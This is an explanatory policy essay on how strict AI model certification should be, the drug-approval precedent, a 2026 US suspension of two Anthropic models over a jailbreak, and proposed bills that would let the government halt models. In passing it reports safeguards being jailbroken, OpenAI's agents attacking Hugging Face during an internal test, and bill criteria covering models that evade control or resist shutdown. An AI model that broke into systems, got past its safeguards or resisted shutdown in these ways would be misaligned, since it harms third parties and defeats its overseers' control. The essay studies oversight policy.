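About 0.23% of the approved models are unsafe, and about 84% of the refused models are safe. The second figure is high mostly because safe models outnumber unsafe ones 49 to 1, rather than because the examiner is careless. Even a small error rate among the safe models therefore produces many false refusals.

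Let B be the average benefit of approving a safe model and H the average harm from approving an unsafe one. Approving every model that passes gains 8,820B and loses 20H, so it pays only if H is less than 441 times B. In general, approval pays if

H/B < (1 − u)(1 − f) / (u(1 − c))

where u is the share of candidates that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe models that the examination catches, and f is the share of safe models that it fails.

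The same calculation applies to the models that fail. Releasing them would gain 980B and lose 180H, so refusing them is worthwhile only if H is more than about 5.4 times B. The examination is therefore useful only when H is between about 5.4 and 441 times B. If H is lower, the failed models should be released too, and if H is higher, even the models that pass should be kept off the market.

The upper limit depends heavily on the share of candidates that are unsafe. If 20% were unsafe, the limit would fall from 441 to 36. If only 0.1% were unsafe, it would rise to about 9,000, but more than 99% of the refused models would be safe. A certifier seldom knows this share, which can change with the certifier's reputation. TRUSTe's experience suggests that a lenient examination attracts worse applicants.

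The certifier can also change the pass mark. A stricter one usually catches more unsafe models but also fails more safe ones. The table below compares four policies for the same 10,000 candidates. The last three columns give the net benefit in multiples of B, excluding the cost of the examination.

| Examination | Unsafe caught | Safe failed | If H = 5B | If H = 50B | If H = 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
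| None | 0% | 0% | 8,800 | −200 | −190,200 |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 9,204 | 5,604 | −70,396 |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 8,720 | 7,820 | −11,180 |
| Strict | 99% | 40% | 5,870 | 5,780 | 3,880 |

When an unsafe model does 5 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the lenient examination is best and the moderate one is worse than no examination. At 50 times, the moderate examination is best. At 1,000 times, only the strict one does more good than harm, although it refuses two in five safe models. The best choice changes from lenient to moderate at about 13 times and from moderate to strict at about 163 times. Above 2,940 times, the certifier should refuse every candidate until it has a better examination. The moderate examination is better than refusing everyone up to the limit of 441 times, but a stricter one may be better well below that limit.

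### Ordinary and catastrophic harm

An agent that writes advertising copy needs only a lenient examination, or none, because the worst likely result is an embarrassing campaign, which may cost the client a few times what a good campaign would earn. The hospital agent needs a stricter examination because a wrong dose can kill a patient, but a pharmacist checks each change and the certifier can withdraw the agent after the first errors.

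A model that could help someone start a pandemic is different because withdrawing it afterwards would not undo the harm. Suppose a safe model of this kind brings $1 billion in benefits and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. Not every unsafe model would cause one, so H depends on how often that happens:

- If 1 unsafe model in 1,000 leads to a pandemic, H is $10 billion, or 10 times B, and the lenient examination is best.
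- If 1 in 100 does, H is 100 times B, which favours the moderate examination.
- If 1 in 10 does, H is 1,000 times B, which favours the strict one.

People who agree about everything except this probability will therefore disagree about how high to set the bar, and examining past models cannot settle the disagreement. Averages may also understate the case for strictness, because a hundred small losses spread over a century are easier to survive than one loss of the same total size, and no amount of benefit from other models would compensate for human extinction.

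Both B and H should measure the difference approval makes. If users can turn to a model that is nearly as good, they lose little when approval is refused, and the standard for approval can be stricter. This supports Anthropic's use of fallback. If criminals can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, refusing another one prevents little harm, and the standard can be looser.

A certifier can set different standards for different uses of a model. Fable 5's classifiers in effect apply a strict standard to virology and a much more lenient one to essays. Developers can also be more lenient with vetted users, because fewer of them will misuse the model. If misuse is a hundred times rarer among registered hospital laboratories than among the public, a developer can allow many requests from the laboratories that it should refuse from the public.

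### The record of drug approval

Drug regulators have faced the same choice for decades. American law has required evidence of safety before sale since 1938. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that their products worked. It also ended a rule that let an application take effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

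The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effects of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated how many would have appeared without the law and concluded that it had caused the whole decline. He also found that ineffective drugs had been only a small part of the market before the law, so it had saved patients little money. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

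In a 1975 comment, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed Peltzman's estimate of the benefits. He had inferred the value of drugs from demand for them, but demand is a poor guide if doctors can't tell whether a drug works, which was one of the problems the law was supposed to solve. He also counted a minor variant of an existing drug as equal to a breakthrough. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to the law.

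Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a serious cost, but Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the entire decline.

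In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined how strict a drug trial should be for each disease. A standard trial accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that has no effect. They weighed the harm from approving such a drug, including its side effects, against the harm from withholding one that works, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

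For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24–28%, roughly ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2–1.5%, so the standard trial was too lenient. These results depend on assumptions about how well a successful drug works and how harmful its side effects are. But like the table of four examinations, they show that one threshold can be too strict for one use and too lenient for another. An AI certifier could likewise accept more risk from a tool for patients with no other treatment than from one that replaces a reliable service.

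### Where AI differs from drugs

Peltzman was mainly concerned with money wasted on drugs that don't work, an ordinary harm to the buyer. His findings are good evidence against requiring proof that an AI product is useful before anyone may sell it, but much weaker evidence against strict standards for models that could harm strangers on a huge scale, because nothing in his data resembles that harm.

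The calculation by disease is also harder to do for AI. Public health agencies count the deaths from pancreatic cancer every year, but no comparable record exists of the harm from unsafe AI models or the benefits lost when a safe one stays off the market. A drug trial can estimate side effects from a sample of patients, but a low failure rate in a sample of requests gives less assurance about an AI model, because attackers look for the requests that make it fail.

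Delay also affects drugs and AI models differently. A drug may stay in use for decades, so a year's delay removes little of its useful life, though patients may die during that year. A leading AI model may have a better successor within months. But a developer can correct an overcautious safeguard with a software update, while a drug company can't change an approved pill without changing the drug. After two months, biology users of Fable 5 could again get answers to most of their ordinary questions. A strict bar at launch is therefore easier to justify for AI than for medicine, provided that somebody is required to measure false refusals and reduce them by a deadline.

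## Who may refuse or suspend a model

A pass mark has little effect on a company that rejects it unless someone has the legal power to refuse or suspend its model. In 2026, no federal statute gave the US government a general power to do this for AI. The government still forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its models.

### A voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can help select those partners. This period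 ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing and created no rights enforceable in court. In Friedman's terms, it was weaker than registration because developers did not have to sign up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. The order also did not specify what would happen if the government found a model too dangerous to release. Ten days later, the government turned to export controls.

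### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

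Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because they restrict access by nationality, not by how people use a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not have worked on the model's safeguards.

If the hospital agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the vendor could have switched to Opus 4.8, but only if the certifier had already tested the agent with it. A European certificate would not have helped, because Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 worldwide.

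The same day, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which it said were minor and already known.

On 30 June, Anthropic named the weaker models that had reproduced Amazon's results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Its first statement had made the Amazon report sound milder than the later one did, because it did not mention the code that showed how to exploit one of the flaws.

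The government's public explanation was much shorter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote afterwards that the government spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither statement explains why the order targeted one developer when competing models could find the same flaws. The government may have had classified evidence, or feared that skilled attackers would get more from the technique than Amazon's researchers had. The fear of jailbreaks had some basis, since the UK's AI Security Institute had also got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

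Politics makes the decision harder to judge. The Department of Defense had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Politico, cited by Bove, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These facts are consistent with the government retaliating against a disobedient company, but also with it using compulsion only after asking.

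The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It also promised to expand the government's early access to new models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside government evaluators, and supply computing power for their tests. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid another suspension.

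### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying the government requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

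The executive order had also given agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review. The administration reportedly finished this framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information. Without the text, outsiders could not check which results would count against a model, how officials chose trusted partners, or whether a developer could contest a decision.

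The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps created a "de facto licensing" system. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the think tank infers that it did so partly out of fear, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible but unproven. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help with testing, or thought a short delay was sensible. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

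This was not a licence by Friedman's definition, because releasing a model without approval was not an offence. But the difference was small for a developer planning a launch. A licence at least comes with published conditions, and a refused applicant can usually appeal. The August framework might include conditions and a right of appeal, but any conditions are secret, which makes them little use to a new developer trying to meet them.

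Officials may need to act quickly because a jailbreak can spread within hours and victims can't undo an attack. They may also be unable to reveal how they know about a threat. These are good reasons to allow an order before a full hearing, but weaker ones for keeping a model off the market for 18 days without a public explanation, since the government could describe the danger in general terms while Anthropic withheld the details of the jailbreak.

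### Bills that would create a power to refuse

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Who would decide | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | In a House committee |
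| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm | Shared privately with lawmakers |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Government safety standards and unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress or a new charter authority for companies, federal officials for high-risk systems | A charter, and a safety demonstration for high-risk systems | Framework without a bill |
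| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | A statutory definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both houses |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of these to a whitelist of models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would require approval before the release of any advanced model, and that private verification organisations would evaluate the models. They say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An earlier bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have had the Department of Energy run the mandatory tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

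The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before release and also before the company used them internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Epoch AI found that the leading model typically keeps its place for seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about eleven times in those 18 months.

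### What counts as imminent danger

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

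The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high bar for "catastrophic". It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by providing weapons help that isn't already publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The bill defines "imminent" much more loosely, as only "present or impending".

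The single-incident rule could exclude a lot of harm. If a model helped 2,000 criminals steal $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers would have to report many problems within 72 hours, including some that have harmed nobody, but the government could act only on large events.

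If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon report would probably not have justified an order under this bill, because a few minor, known flaws are unlikely to lead to a billion-dollar attack. Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws would help it less. The bill excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion doesn't let a developer excuse dangerous information just because a rival's chatbot provides it too, whereas the severity scale for jailbreaks has the weakness of allowing that excuse. A developer could still argue, however, that a rival chatbot makes the help "publicly available" under the clause on weapons.

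The bill also asks licensed auditors to assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. "Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Choosing a pass mark involves the same comparison, between B and H, and auditors would have the same trouble estimating the probability of a disaster.

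### Orders after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would work more like a blocklist, since a system could run until something went wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the main rules. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

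The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If that revenue test applied to each model separately, it would have excluded Fable 5 in June, because the model was three days old. The bill, which was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, might also not have covered that attack. It covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing, but the attack began in a test with an unreleased model.

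### A judge before the order

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, according to a Politico report cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill's damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

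Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also suit Anthropic well, since the company is in dispute with the Pentagon and the proposal would prevent the Pentagon from suspending its models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed caused damage over $1 billion or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful because the draft covers future risk, but a judge would have no past case of that size for comparison.

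In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those orders in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they had not settled how much power the government should have. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

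A company can usually seek review of an ordinary agency order under the Administrative Procedure Act, even if the new law doesn't mention appeals. But Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, from that kind of review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, though these are harder to win than a complaint that officials ignored the evidence.

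### Charters and bans

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies as well as their riskiest products. Under her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to build AI. A new federal authority would approve smaller companies, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would also have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release.

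Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for examining companies supports part of this plan, but not a vote in Congress on each large company. In the early nineteenth century, American state legislatures granted bank charters one by one, which encouraged bribery and political favouritism. New York replaced this practice in 1838 with a law that let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank. An AI charter based on fixed conditions would also be less open to these abuses. Jayapal's framework also doesn't yet define "AI company".

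The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would leave less to case-by-case judgement. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the Act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban could cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a very dangerous model might fall outside it if all the criteria were required.

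### Prospects in the new Congress

The November elections made a federal law more likely, but they did not make any particular version more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, which is too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

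Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since been revising the bill, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes. Two Democrats and one Republican back the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the only bipartisan bill among the three strongest.

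Six large technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may find that a model is dangerous, but the accord does not replace a legal power to stop its release.

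### Prior restraint and due process

Developers could challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would harm national security.

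Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. The comparison with AI models is also imperfect, because other programmers could read the ideas in Bernstein's source code, and nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. A developer could reply that people do read the model's answers, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

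Even if courts did treat a release as speech, some licensing might survive. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system because it lacked safeguards against wrongful censorship. The Court required a censor to either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected, and a judge had to decide promptly.

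Courts are more willing to uphold rules that don't depend on what a speaker says. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permits for large events in parks without requiring all of these safeguards, partly because the city had clear standards that a court could review. A law based on whether a model can help build a weapon would be easier to defend than one based on the model's political answers. A standard like China's, which lists subversion of state power among its risks, would almost certainly fail.

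Informal government pressure can violate the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated these notices as censorship, although the distributors were formally free to ignore them. If releasing a model is speech, a developer could make a similar argument about a government request backed by the threat of export controls. The developer would have to prove the threat, however, and a company that wants good relations with the government may never sue.

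The Fifth Amendment separately bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a US naval site. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though the order concerned national security. If Anthropic's description of the June letter is accurate, a court could have found similar faults in the letter. Courts do allow officials to act first in an emergency, for example to seize spoiled food, if the owner can contest the decision afterwards.

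### A short order with a deadline

These cases suggest how Congress could reconcile speed with a fair hearing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for three days after finding in writing that it met a defined test. To extend the suspension, the government would have to convince a judge. The developer would receive the unclassified evidence, and a lawyer with security clearance could examine the rest. The law would forbid any condition about political opinions in a model's output.

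Suppose that suspending a model costs its users $20 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model in use causes an average of $500 million in harm a day. If a judge needs three days to decide whether a report of danger is right, leaving the model in use until then causes $1.5 billion in harm if the report is right, while suspending it costs $60 million if the report is wrong. Suspending the model first is therefore better if the report has more than about a 4% chance of being right. This depends on the judge's deadline, because a mistaken suspension that lasted 18 days would cost $360 million.

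The government should also have to try the same jailbreak on competing models before the hearing. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the flaws, and an independent laboratory could have checked that over the weekend. If a competitor's model gave the same help, officials would have to act against both or explain why they had singled one out. The test would take little effort, and it would check for favouritism and show whether the suspended model added any danger.

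The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of such favouritism. A president could name his own party as a trusted partner before an election but exclude the opposition, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Secrecy makes both easier. It also harms an honest government, because the public can't tell a justified refusal from revenge.

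Denying the government the power to refuse a model would not remove this danger. Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, and may have been right, but another developer could also resist withdrawing a model that really was dangerous. The events of June also showed that, without a specific statute, a president still has broad powers designed for other purposes, which give the company fewer protections. A narrow law could leave less room for abuse if it also stopped the government from using those broader powers to get round it.

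A court hearing protects a company from a wrongful refusal, but it doesn't help the public when the regulator approves a model it should have refused. An administration could decline to act against a developer it favours, and the developer would have no reason to appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal agency could then suspend the model. Congress could require the regulator to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and let states keep stronger laws of their own. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place.
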